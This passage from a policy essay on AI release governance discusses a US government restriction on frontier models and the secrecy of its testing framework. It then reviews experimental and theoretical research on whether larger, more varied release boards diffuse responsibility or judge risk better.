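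Meanwhile, outsiders had lost another source of information. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, evaluates frontier models before release and had published some of its findings. Officials told it to pause those public reports while agencies implemented the June order, according to Gizmodo, citing a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources.

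Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, requested the AI testing framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It sued on 1 September. The two sides then made an agreement about the request, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November.

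Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) examines the index that came with the refusal. Officials found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. Most of the other records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model before its release. The government says the names come from the companies' confidential customer lists. Officials cited a draft executive order from May as the framework's legal basis, but they also withheld that draft. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

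Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A company's customer list is commercially sensitive, and the names of firms with early access to a powerful hacking tool would interest foreign spies. The case for withholding the framework is much weaker. The government withheld it partly under an exemption for information classified on national-security grounds, although the official quoted in August had implied that the framework was unclassified. Protect Democracy wanted the procedure, the participants and the terms, not the classified tests or thresholds. Publishing at least the procedure would not tell an attacker how to get past a test.

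A Semafor columnist suggested more charitably in August that the government was not hiding its method, because it did not really have one yet. This is fairly plausible, since the whole framework is only seven pages long. But officials were already using whatever method they had to decide who could use the most capable models, and companies could still have learned something from a rough draft of the rules.

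### Speed, secrets and an elected superior

A single office can act faster than any broad body. No assembly of companies, utilities, allied governments and members of the public could have met within ninety minutes, let alone agreed. If officials had learned that a hostile intelligence service was about to use Mythos 5 in an attack, even a day of consultation might have been too long. Nobody outside the government knows whether officials had such information.

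The speed also did harm, because a restriction aimed at foreigners cut off Americans as well, presumably including people who were using the models to find and fix flaws in software. Officials could have learned this in advance by asking Anthropic how it checked nationality. Perhaps they did know and wanted the models gone altogether, but then the letter was misleading about the decision.

Speed matters most when a release can't be undone, as with open models, whose weights anyone can download. Yet the framework leaves out open models. The government arranged to look early only at the models it could most easily recall.

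Access to secret information is a better argument for a government office. Neither OpenAI's safety committee nor Anthropic's trustees can be expected to know what foreign intelligence services are planning. But secret information helps only if the office asks the agencies that hold it, and Kessler told Congress that no interagency review had taken place. By acting alone, the office may therefore have given up part of the advantage that justified leaving the decision to the government. A court or congressional committee can also hear sensitive evidence in private while the standard that the evidence has to meet remains public.

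Lutnick also answers to Trump, who was elected and can dismiss him. Under Grant and Keohane's delegation model, this is a proper chain of accountability, and a longer one than Anthropic's self-selecting trustees have. It is still a weak constraint on any single decision about an AI model, because voters judge a president on his whole record and the Constitution bars Trump from running again. The arrangement does worse under the participation model, because the people the letter singled out were foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections.

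An office close to an elected politician is also open to pressure. Trump was due to sign a near-identical order on 21 May but cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had called him to argue that the order's 90-day review window would slow American companies in their race with China, according to R&D World. The order he signed in June allowed up to 30 days. Their argument may have been right, but Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that build such models, and they could reach the president by phone when people living near the water utility could not.

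Politicians can also put pressure on companies. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February, after the company tried to insist on limits to the military use of its models, and wanted to designate it a "supply chain risk". Transformer suspects that the June letter was part of this feud. Two facts count against that reading. The government also restricted OpenAI, with which it was not feuding, and Anthropic's models returned fairly quickly. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Published reasons would have helped settle the matter. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether officials acted honestly or vindictively.

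The decision of 12 June had some of the parts of accountability that Bovens lists. The actor was clearly identified, more so than in many company decisions. There was also a forum of sorts, because a congressional committee questioned Kessler in public, though this was at a budget hearing and another official had signed the letter. But Congress lacked an explanation it could test. Protect Democracy argues in its lawsuit that Congress cannot properly oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that a court cannot review an action it cannot identify. Consequences were possible, since Congress could still cut the bureau's budget or change the law, but there is no sign that Lutnick or anyone else has faced any.

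The restriction on GPT-5.6 scores lower because Altman attributed the request only to "the US government". The choice of trusted partners may score lowest. Conner imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuses it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but while the list of partners stays secret, the party denied access might never find out.

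### The new task force

In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" that might have filled some of these gaps. Its job is to coordinate federal work on AI, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Ruberry (2026) writes in *Trump unveils AI task force* that Clayton and Ferguson lead it together. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

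The task force involves more agencies than the decision of 12 June did, and Clayton's membership gives it a direct link to secret intelligence. Trump also said that it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, so the water utility might finally get a hearing. But this outreach is only consultation, since Trump announced no duty to respond to what these groups say. He also announced no power for the task force to approve, delay or withdraw a model, and left open whether Lutnick would have to consult it before signing another letter.

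## Do people take less responsibility when a group decides?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick alone signed the June letter that took Anthropic's models offline, whereas at OpenAI several people share the decision to release a model. Alexander Hamilton objected to shared power because the public cannot tell whom to blame. Another possible problem is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member takes less care because the others are deciding too. If this happens on release boards, it is a reason to leave deployment decisions to one person or very few.

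### Bystanders and many hands

The idea comes from research on emergencies. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané described the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help someone in trouble when others could help too. In a typical experiment, a participant sees a staged accident, such as an injury to the experimenter, either alone or with others. *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) cites two reviews that cover more than two hundred such experiments. People in groups were less likely to help in 89 per cent of the studies in a 1981 review, and in 70 per cent of those in a 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues.

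These percentages describe the individual bystander, but the victim needs only one person to help. Campos-Mercade reanalysed the 2011 data and found that, of the 80 studies that allowed a comparison, the victim was more likely to get help from a group in 48 and from a lone bystander in 32. Suppose that a lone bystander helps half the time, and that each of three bystanders independently helps 30 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of the three helps is about 66 per cent (1 − 0.7³). In the studies, groups tended to do worse only where a lone bystander would help more than about 80 per cent of the time.

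The problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980, is the difficulty of telling afterwards who was responsible for a group's decision, while diffusion of responsibility makes the group's members feel less responsible when they decide. Each can make the other worse. For example, an official who expects nobody to trace a decision has less reason to be careful. They can also occur separately. The minutes might record exactly who voted to release the model that got partway into a simulated water utility, even though each of those members felt that the others had really decided.

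A committee vote differs a lot from an emergency in the street. Bystanders may not realise that anything is wrong, may take their cue from other people's calm, and may hope that someone more capable will step in. The members of a release board have an agenda, a test report and the job of deciding. One bystander is enough to help, but a board member can vote no and the model can still be released. Instead of the bystander's excuse that someone else will help, a board member has the excuse that one vote makes no difference. Economists have tested how far people use this excuse.

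### Eight people and eight mice

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019), Falk, Neuber and Szech offered 252 people in Bonn, mainly students, a choice between €10 and saving a mouse's life. The mice were healthy but unsuitable for the research they were bred for. Before choosing, the participants watched a video of mice being gassed. They learned only afterwards that all of the mice would have been gassed if not for the experiment.

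Among the 252 participants, 124 each decided alone about one mouse, and 46.0 per cent took the money. The other 128 were in groups of eight, each with eight mice. A member who chose the money got €10 whatever the others did, but if even one member chose it, all eight mice died. The members chose at the same time and could not talk to each other. Every group lost all its mice because at least one member took the money. Overall, 58.6 per cent of group members took it, and chance alone would produce a difference this large from those who decided alone about one time in twenty-five.

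Falk and colleagues attribute the difference to how likely each person's choice was to decide the outcome. In a group, a refusal saves the mice only if the other seven members also refuse. If each of them refuses with probability q, the chance of that is q⁷, or 0.8 per cent when q is one half. Anyone who expects those odds gives up €10 by refusing, with almost no chance of saving the mice.

The participants' own estimates fit this explanation. Those who thought it unlikely that all the others had refused were much more likely to take the money themselves (rank correlation −0.54). People might have adjusted their estimates to excuse a choice they had already made, so for a later version of the experiment the researchers paid uninvolved observers to guess. The observers' estimates were about the same as the participants'. Not everyone reasoned from consequences, however. Among the people who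 were certain they could not save the mice, 17.9 per cent still refused the money.

The later version replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people who decided alone, 39.7 per cent kept €10 for themselves, compared with 58.3 per cent in groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed all eight donations. In an unexpected second round, the selfish share barely changed among those deciding alone but rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups, whose members had just learned that somebody had destroyed the donations. A member's choice mattered only if the other seven all chose the donation. Based on first-round choices, the chance of that was about 0.2 per cent, and nearly everyone had guessed higher. A standing committee also meets repeatedly, so its members would have time to learn that they had similarly overestimated their influence.

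Another 240 people made the charity decision one after another, knowing what earlier members of their group had chosen. Those who went first took the money about as often as people who decided alone. But of the 153 people who found the donation already destroyed, all but eight took the money.

The fate of the mice is weaker evidence of diffusion than it looks. If people in groups had behaved like people deciding alone, 54 per cent would have refused the money, and all eight members of a group would have refused less than 1 per cent of the time (0.54⁸). Nearly all the mice would have died even if nobody had felt less responsible. Deciding in a group raised the share of people taking the money by 12.6 percentage points. The rest of the increase in deaths comes from the rule that one member taking the money was enough to kill all the group's mice.

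The AI industry as a whole works a little like a board on which a single yes releases a model, though no leading company is known to have such a board. If several developers can build a model that breaks into water utilities, the public is exposed as soon as one of them releases it, and each can argue that its own restraint would achieve nothing. Falk and colleagues call this argument the replacement logic. One of their examples is Boris Johnson, who as a British minister defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying that other Western countries would happily take over the business. Changing the size of one company's board would do little to weaken this excuse, because it depends on what competitors do.

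### Voting by majority

Most committees decide by majority, and under that rule the effect seems to disappear. In *Voting and (im)moral behavior*, Hansson, Persson and Tinghög (2022) ran three experiments in which 1,983 people chose, alone or by voting in a group, between taking money for themselves and leaving it to a charity. In the first experiment, 574 students in Sweden chose between 63 kronor (about $7.50) and 20 doses of measles vaccine for children. The money was the choice of 21.1 per cent of those who decided alone and got the votes of 21.4 per cent of those in groups of 49.

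The other two experiments recruited adults online and put them in groups of five. When a majority vote decided whether to take money from a donation, people chose to take it 44 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for people who decided alone. If voting had any effect, it made people slightly less selfish. In the last experiment, each member proposed an amount to take, and the middle proposal applied to all five. Voters proposed an average of 17.2 tokens out of a possible 30, and people deciding alone took 16.7, a difference well within chance. In both experiments, people's beliefs about how likely they were to decide the outcome did not predict their choices.

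The results from groups of 49 are hard to reconcile with the idea that people stop caring when their vote hardly matters. Voters in these groups were as generous as people whose choice decided the outcome. Yet a single vote could decide the result only if the other 48 split evenly, and the chance of that was roughly one in 100,000 because nearly four in five voters chose the vaccine.

Hansson and colleagues suggest that social norms may explain the contrast with the mouse experiment, because people may feel a stronger obligation to behave well when they vote. A simpler difference is when people lost money. In the mouse experiment, refusing always cost €10 but saved the mice only if everyone else refused. In the voting experiments, the majority's choice applied to everyone, so a vote for the charity cost the voter money only if it decided the outcome.

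Algebra adapted from Falk and colleagues' model shows why this matters. Let p be a person's chance of being pivotal, and let c be how bad they think the harm is, as a multiple of the money on offer. For someone in the mouse experiment who cares only about consequences, refusing gives up 1 for certain and prevents c with probability p, so they refuse only if p × c is greater than 1. If p is 10 per cent, they must mind the deaths more than ten times as much as they want the €10. Under majority rule, a vote to refuse gives up 1 with probability p and prevents c with the same probability, so p cancels out and the voter refuses whenever c is greater than 1, as someone deciding alone would. This could explain both sets of results, but neither team tested it against the alternatives.

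For a release board, this would mean that the number of members matters less than whether voting no hurts them personally. A member who owns shares in the company gains from a profitable release however they voted. This resembles the Swedish vote and gives no particular reason to expect the group to make this member more reckless. But if the chief executive holds it against members who vote no, they are worse off even if the model is released, like someone who refuses €10 to save mice that will die anyway.

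*A rationale for unanimity in committees*, a theoretical and experimental paper, finds that majority rule encourages members to free-ride rather than share what they know when they have private payoffs that depend on their own votes. They free-ride because each vote only sometimes matters. Requiring unanimity reduces free-riding because it spreads responsibility for the decision equally. Earlier research had found unanimity to be a poor rule for pooling information, so its advantage depends on members having such private payoffs.

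A low chance of casting the deciding vote can even make people more generous, because a generous vote is then unlikely to lose them money. Momsen and Ohndorf (2022), in *Expressive voting versus information avoidance*, had students in Innsbruck choose between more money and a larger contribution to cutting greenhouse gas emissions. When no more than a euro was at stake, 57 per cent of choices in groups of three were selfish, compared with 41 per cent in groups of eleven. One vote was decisive in 38 per cent of the small groups' decisions and 13 per cent of the large groups'. With larger sums, the large groups were no longer more generous than the small ones. People deciding alone were about as generous as the groups of eleven. Some of the "selfish" votes may have been meant kindly, because they also raised the other members' pay.

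In other sessions, the students had to click a button to find out which option did more for the climate. Clicking cost practically nothing, but many did not click, and the difference between small and large groups disappeared. Momsen and Ohndorf conclude that the students preferred to escape the conflict between money and principle by avoiding information. A release board member who would vote against a model after reading about the simulated break-in can likewise leave that annex unread and vote yes with a clear conscience. One person deciding alone can do the same, so a smaller board would not solve this.

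Ginzburg and Lekfuangfu (2022), in *Counting on my vote not counting*, studied committees voting on a charitable proposal. According to their model, people are more willing to vote for such a proposal when the committee is larger or the voting rule is stricter, because a single vote is then less likely to decide the outcome. Their laboratory results were consistent with this. A large vote for a worthy cause may therefore include people who are relying on it to fail. If a board needed four votes out of five to halt a release, some members might vote to halt it to protect their reputations, confident that the model would be released anyway.

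Voting together may also bring out motives that have little to do with responsibility. In Nautilus' *Envy at the Ballot Box*, a researcher who looked for diffusion of responsibility in voting reports that voters were neither more selfish nor more generous than people deciding alone, but were less willing to let someone else have a windfall.

### What one "no" can do

Under majority rule, if each colleague is equally likely to vote either way, one member's vote decides the outcome 37.5 per cent of the time in a body of five and 17.6 per cent in a body of 21. Making the body about four times larger therefore roughly halves one member's chance of casting the deciding vote.

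Enlarging a board reduces each member's chance of casting the deciding vote far more when most members already agree. If each colleague has a 90 per cent chance of voting for release, a member's vote decides the outcome about 5 per cent of the time on a board of five and less than once in 100,000 times on a board of 21. A lone doubter on the larger board would rarely change the outcome by voting, but could still change it by persuading other members.

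The table gives the chance that one member's "no" blocks a model's release under three rules, assuming colleagues vote independently. Real colleagues read the same test report and talk to each other, so their votes tend to match and the true figures would differ.

| Rule | 5 members, each colleague 50% for release | 21 members, each colleague 50% for release | 5 members, each colleague 90% for release | 21 members, each colleague 90% for release | What happens if the "no" is not pivotal |
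|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One "yes" releases the model | 6.3% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | practically 0 | The model goes out anyway |
| A majority releases it | 37.5% | 17.6% | 4.9% | 0.0006% | It may go out or be held back |
| One "no" stops it | 6.3% | 0.0001% | 65.6% | 12.2% | Someone else has already stopped it |

When colleagues are evenly divided, a refusal is as likely to be pivotal under the mouse experiment's rule, where one "yes" is enough for release, as under a veto, where one "no" is enough to stop it. But a refusal that isn't pivotal has opposite outcomes under the two rules. In the mouse experiment, the mice died anyway. When release needs unanimity, one objector can always stop it, so an objection fails to be pivotal only when somebody else has also objected. A member with a veto therefore cannot claim that objecting would have been useless.

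A group member who did not object can say that somebody else was bound to, which is the same excuse bystanders use. Campos-Mercade tested a situation of this kind with 378 people in Hamburg. One, two or three of them, with €10 each, could pay €3 so that a stranger with nothing would receive €5, and one payment was enough. Across all the rounds, people paid 56 per cent of the time when they were the only one who could, 43 per cent in pairs and 36 per cent in threes.

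He then told participants how many members of their pool of six had been willing to pay when alone. In groups of three, 60 per cent of the willing participants paid when most of the pool was unwilling, but only 40 per cent did when most of it was willing. They were less likely to pay when they expected other willing people to be in their group.

A veto therefore helps less than it first appears to. If a company fills its release board with people who care deeply about safety, each might leave the objection to one of the others. A lone sceptic among enthusiasts could not expect anyone else to object. Still, a group can be more likely than one person to produce an objection, even if each member is less likely to object. At the overall rates in the Hamburg experiment, the stranger gets the money 56 per cent of the time from a single person and about 74 per cent of the time from three (1 − 0.64³).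 The lone person did better only where most people were willing to pay. A chair could require every member to say yes or no aloud, as launch controllers do before a rocket launch, so that nobody can leave the objection to others by keeping quiet.

### Feeling responsible and getting the blame

People report feeling less responsible when they decide together. El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami (2022), in *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, had 40 people choose between gambles while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Participants chose alone, with one partner, or in a group of five that went by majority vote, and sometimes someone else chose for them. They rated themselves less responsible from each of these conditions to the next, and a brain signal about a quarter of a second after they saw the result also weakened.

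Adding one partner lowered the ratings by about three quarters of a standard deviation, while going from two people to five lowered them by only another quarter. This suggests that most of the drop comes from adding a second decider, and that enlarging a small board adds little to it. But the decision rule changed along with the group size. In pairs, the computer used only one of the two choices, so each person had a 50 per cent chance of settling the outcome. In groups of five, the majority decided, so one person's vote settled the outcome only if the other four split evenly. The chance of that is 37.5 per cent if each is equally likely to vote either way. The ratings may have followed these odds more than the number of people.

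Participants lowered their responsibility ratings after losing alone, but not after losing in a group that had chosen as they did, so they were not using the group to avoid blame. They did claim extra credit when the group won. The gambles hurt nobody and losing meant only a missed bonus, so the experiment measured how responsible people felt, not whether people who feel less responsible behave worse. The Swedish voters give some reason to doubt that they do.

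Outsiders also judge people less harshly for acting in a group, at least when the act causes harm. Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, asked 1,002 Americans how much punishment a character in a short story deserved. In one story, a climber notices that a friend's new harness is faulty, straps her into it and sends her up first, and the friend falls to her death. In another version, three climbers do this together. Participants wanted a milder punishment for the same character when she had acted with others, both for deliberate and for accidental deaths, but not for failed attempts.

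Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that people see each member of a group as a smaller part of the cause. In two further experiments, the reduction in punishment for group members was much smaller for offences that shocked people but had no victim. An earlier study of court records suggested that judges sentence lone offenders more harshly than those who offend in groups, but a follow-up experiment could not confirm this.

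If an attacker used the released model against a real water utility, the public might therefore punish each of five executives less harshly than one who had decided alone. An executive who foresaw this would have a little less to fear from voting yes. The effect on the whole group is less clear, because five slightly reduced punishments can add up to more than one full punishment. The climbers in the story also fastened the harness themselves, whereas the executives would be further from the damage and could blame the attacker.

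### From the laboratory to a release board

None of these participants was deciding about AI, so anything said here about release boards is inference. Most were students or people who had signed up online, and most choices were worth a few euros. They had no professional duty to the mice or the children, and nobody was going to publish their votes. In the mouse experiment, the money came in sealed envelopes, so even the people who handed it over could not tell who had earned what.

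Several of these differences probably make people behave worse in the laboratory than they would in a boardroom. A director whose vote and reasons might become public has more to lose by carelessly approving a release than an anonymous student does. The higher stakes could make directors either more careful or less. An attack on a water utility is far worse than the death of eight mice, but a director who opposes a release may be risking their career, while the students risked only €10.

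The Bonn experiment differs from the board's decision most in what people knew. The participants in Bonn had read exactly what would happen to the mice, so those who took the money knowingly accepted the harm for their own gain. The testers of the water-utility model disagree about whether it could do any harm at all, and a board member who wants the revenue can also sincerely believe that the simulation was too easy. Such a member may feel fully responsible for the decision and still get it wrong.

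Within these limits, the experiments give little reason to think that a board of nine would be more reckless than a board of five just because it has more members. They give more reason to worry about a board of any size whose members suffer personally for objecting and expect to lose the vote. Suppose three of the five executives have already told the chief executive that they support the release. A fourth, who found the simulated break-in alarming, could not stop the release by voting no and would get a reputation for being difficult. Removing two supporters from the board would not help much if the chief executive still tracked who objected.

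## Do larger or more varied groups judge risk better?

A larger board might judge the evidence better, however responsible its members feel. A single executive could easily misjudge whether the water-utility model is dangerous. If several people judge this separately and then vote, some of their mistakes should cancel out.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet put this idea in mathematical form in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the assumptions. A group votes by majority between two options, one of which is correct whatever the group decides. Every member has the same better-than-even chance of picking the correct option. The members also err independently, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these assumptions, adding members (in pairs, to avoid ties) makes the majority more likely to be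 right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

If each member of a board is independently right 70 per cent of the time about whether a model is dangerous, the chance that a majority of five is right is 83.7 per cent (10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵). With 21 members it is 97.4 per cent, so the board of five would make about six times as many mistakes.

These are averages over all votes, and a close vote deserves less confidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. Their majority is right 93.8 per cent of the time overall, but only 84.5 per cent of the time when they split 8–6. By the same formula, the chance of being right depends only on the margin and not on the number of voters, so an 11–10 vote on a board of 21 equally accurate members is right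 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single member. A company that announces only that its board approved a release leaves out the margin, which outsiders would need to judge how much confidence the decision deserves.

The theorem also assumes that the new members are as good as the old ones. If two people who are each right 60 per cent of the time join an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority of the three is right only 79.2 per cent of the time. If the newcomers are each right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right 92.8 per cent of the time, which is better than the expert alone. According to *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025), the best rule weights each vote by the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right. Under this rule, the expert would outvote the two weaker newcomers combined. But a release board makes few decisions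 and may never find out whether a model it held back was dangerous, so it has almost no record from which to calculate the weights.

### When everyone reads the same report

*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) calls independence "arguably the most consequential" of the assumptions in real settings. Suppose that all the members follow one shared source half the time, that this source is right 70 per cent of the time, and that they judge independently the rest of the time. A board of five is then right 76.8 per cent of the time (half of 70 plus half of 83.7). A board of 21 is right 83.7 per cent of the time, the same as five members who always judge independently. No number of members could do better than 85 per cent.

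A secret ballot stops members from copying one another, but they can still make the same mistake because they saw the same evidence or learned the same methods. A cleverer voting rule would not help either. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that as members' errors become perfectly correlated, the advantage of a fixed-size committee over a single voter shrinks to zero, however the committee combines its votes.

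A release board has a severe form of this problem if the company runs the tests and gives every member the same results. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) analyses a courtroom jury in this position. Jurors can misread the evidence, or they can read it correctly when it is misleading, as when the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. Adding jurors corrects for misreadings but not for misleading evidence, so a very large jury is right only as often as the evidence points to the correct verdict.

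Suppose the company's test report supports the right conclusion 80 per cent of the time, and each member reads it correctly five times out of six. Each member is then right 70 per cent of the time, as before. But if the simulated utility was too easy to break into, most members of a large board will overestimate the danger together. Because they all rely on the same report, the board can't be right more than 80 per cent of the time. Five members who each had an independent report would do better. A second set of tests by someone outside the company would probably help such a board more than ten extra members.

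A unanimous vote is also weaker evidence than it seems. Dietrich and List show that even a unanimous vote in a jury of ten million might not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If danger and safety seemed equally likely beforehand, and the report is equally reliable in either case, a unanimous vote that the model is safe could never justify more than 80 per cent confidence.

### When adding members makes things worse

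In all these cases a larger board is at least slightly better than a smaller one. *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (Kao and Couzin, 2014) describes a case in which a larger group can be worse. The paper is about animal groups, such as a school of fish choosing a direction, but its model applies to any majority vote. Each member decides separately whether to rely on a shared cue or on their own information.

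Suppose that each board member has a 40 per cent chance of relying on the company's summary and otherwise investigates alone, and that both methods are right 70 per cent of the time. On a very large board, about 42 per cent of the members will have investigated and reached the right answer (0.6 × 0.7). They lose the vote if the summary is wrong and win if it is right, because the members who relied on it then vote with them. The summary therefore determines the outcome, even though most members ignored it. A small board sometimes has, by chance, enough members who investigated and reached the right answer to outvote the others when the summary is wrong. A large board could do this reliably only if more than 71 per cent of its members investigated for themselves (1/(2 × 0.7)).

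The table compares the four cases. In each, a member voting alone is right 70 per cent of the time. The cases differ only in how the members' errors are linked.

| Members | Errors are independent | All follow one source half the time | All read one report, which is right 80% of the time | Each separately follows a shared summary 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
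| 5 | 83.7% | 76.8% | 77.9% | 77.5% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 83.7% | 80.0% | 76.8% |
| Limit for a very large board | 100% | 85% | 80% | 70% |

The three kinds of shared error give nearly the same result on a board of five, but their results differ more as the board grows. So a designer who doesn't know how members' errors are linked can be fairly confident that five people are better than one, but much less confident that 21 are better than five. If a body has to be large for other reasons, splitting it into subgroups may recover some accuracy. *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy* finds that subgroups make a large group behave like a smaller one, which helps when a shared cue would otherwise dominate. None of these models includes discussion, during which members might notice that they are all quoting the same summary.

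Small groups can also do better when some questions are so hard that most experts get them wrong. The Santa Fe Institute describes a model by Mirta Galesic and colleagues in which groups of about five to seven beat larger ones on a mixture of mostly easy questions and a few hard ones. If each expert is right 90 per cent of the time on easy questions and 40 per cent on hard ones, going from five experts to 21 raises the group's accuracy by less than one percentage point on the easy questions and lowers it by about 14 on the hard ones. The small group does better on hard questions because it is more likely to contain, by chance, a majority who are right. The effect is real, but it is a slightly odd reason to prefer a small release board. If the directors suspected that most experts were wrong about cyber risk, they would do better to find out why than to rely on a small group being right by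 chance.

### Committees that set interest rates

The closest experiments to a board reading technical evidence come from the study of central banks. *Leadership in Groups* (Blinder and Morgan, 2008) had 252 Berkeley students run a simulated economy. In each game, they set an interest rate for 20 simulated quarters, trying to keep unemployment at 5 per cent and inflation at 2 per cent. At a random moment, demand rose or fell, and players had to detect the change from noisy figures. They scored up to 100 points, and lost ten in any quarter when they changed the rate. Each student played 12 games alone, then 12 in a group of four or eight that could talk freely and decided by majority, and then 12 more alone.

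Groups scored 86.6 on average and individuals 81.1. Some of that gap comes from practice, because the average for individuals includes their first games, when they scored about 77. After playing in a group they scored around 85 alone, much closer to the groups' result, though they may have learned some of this from one another. An earlier experiment at Princeton, *Are two heads better than one*, had also found that groups did better, whether they decided by majority or unanimously. In neither experiment did groups wait for more data than individuals before acting. (Blinder and Morgan did not compare how many minutes the decisions took.)

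Groups of eight beat groups of four by 2.3 points. The difference fell to 1.3 points after adjusting for the players' skill, and to about one point, which could easily be luck, after also adjusting for the larger groups' better chance of including a very good player. The larger groups seem to have done better mainly because they changed the rate slightly less often. Having a leader, chosen for scoring highest when playing alone, made no measurable difference.

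Condorcet's theorem probably explains only part of these results, since the students talked and their votes were far from independent. Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot (2005) tried to separate the causes in *Committees versus individuals*, using the same kind of game with committees of five at the London School of Economics. Majority voting accounted for some of the improvement, but a significant part also came from sharing information and watching how others voted. A release board that only collected votes by email would lose the improvement that comes from this interaction.

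Evidence from real central banks also favours moderate size. *Too Many Cooks* (Berger and Nitsch, 2011) compared more than 30 countries between 1960 and 2006 and found that inflation was lowest where the central bank's committee had about five to nine members. But whatever leads a country to choose a committee of that size may also keep its inflation low, and low inflation is only one sign of good decisions. A central bank also gets new figures every month and can reverse a mistake, whereas a company can't take back a model's weights once it has released them.

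### What members know and where they come from

Advocates of breadth often want variety as well as numbers, but variety can mean different backgrounds or different knowledge. A board of nine people from nine countries has fairly uniform knowledge if they all trained in machine learning and read the same report. Five people from one town might include a pump engineer, a network administrator and a nurse who knows how long the hospital could manage without water, so they would know very different things about an attack on the water utility despite their similar backgrounds.

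In theory, varied knowledge helps a group because people who use different information are less likely to make the same mistake. In a simulation, *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making* compared groups whose members all used the same cues in the same order with groups whose members did not. Adding members didn't help the uniform groups, since every member gave the same answer, but it could help the varied ones. The London experiment supports this indirectly, because sharing information is useful only when people start with different information.

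The evidence on social background is thinner. At Berkeley, the mix of men and women in a group did not help predict its score. VoxEU's *Enough is enough*, which summarises an earlier version of the central-bank study, reports little evidence that a committee's composition affected economic outcomes. Neither result is strong evidence about a release board, because where someone grew up is unlikely to matter much in an interest-rate game but could matter a great deal in predicting how people will misuse a model or whom an attack will hurt. Background helps accuracy where it brings knowledge that the other members lack. A company could look for that knowledge directly, but it may not know what it is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that people excluded for lacking a university education may be just as competent as the people who would exclude them.

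Blinder and Morgan found that a wider spread of individual scores within a group neither helped nor hurt it. Those scores measured how well the students played, so the finding doesn't show whether it helps a group to have members who know different things.

### Decisions without a right answer

Everything so far assumes that one option is correct. The question of whether the model could break into a real water utility has a correct answer, even if nobody can give it yet. But the decision to release the model also depends on how much risk is worth taking, and for whose benefit.

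Suppose two board members agree that releasing the model carries a 5 per cent chance of a successful attack. One thinks an attack would be ten times as bad as a needless delay, and the other thinks a hundred times. If an attack is L times as bad as a needless delay, holding the model back is the better choice whenever the chance of an attack is above 1/(1 + L). That threshold is about 9 per cent for the first member, who should vote to release the model, and about 1 per cent for the second, who should vote to hold it back. Both have read the tests correctly, and better tests might not lead them to vote the same way.

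The Berkeley experiment avoided this problem because all the students were playing for the same score, which treated a point of unemployment as exactly as bad as a point of inflation. Blinder and Morgan acknowledge that members of a real committee may disagree about those weights. A committee of people who had lost their jobs might choose different weights from a committee of pensioners, and there would be no common score for judging which had done better.

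A company can give part of the question a right answer by setting a standard in advance. If it publishes the highest risk it will accept, its board can be right or wrong about whether a model exceeds that limit. But someone still has to choose the limit, and if the company does so alone, the people who receive the revenue decide how much danger the people exposed to it should accept. Some philosophers think that moral questions also have correct answers, in which case a jury theorem could apply to them too, but a board would still have no agreed way to check whether it had found one.

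Here the case for breadth rests on fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one argument that people have a right to an equal opportunity for influence, even if others would decide better. The philosopher David Estlund, more cautiously, accepts that some people judge better than others but thinks nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. Both arguments are about democratic government, and a company that releases a product does not rule anyone in the ordinary sense. But the people in the town have a similar complaint, because they cannot opt out of an attack on their water supply.

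Galesic makes much the same distinction. She does not want small groups to replace referendums or national elections, because in those votes "different people simply prefer different things", and she also thinks under-represented groups should be heard. Fairness is a good reason to give the townspeople a say in how much risk is acceptable, but a much weaker reason to have them vote on whether the simulation was too easy, since they too would presumably want whoever is most likely to be right to answer that question.

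## Can a broad body be held to account?

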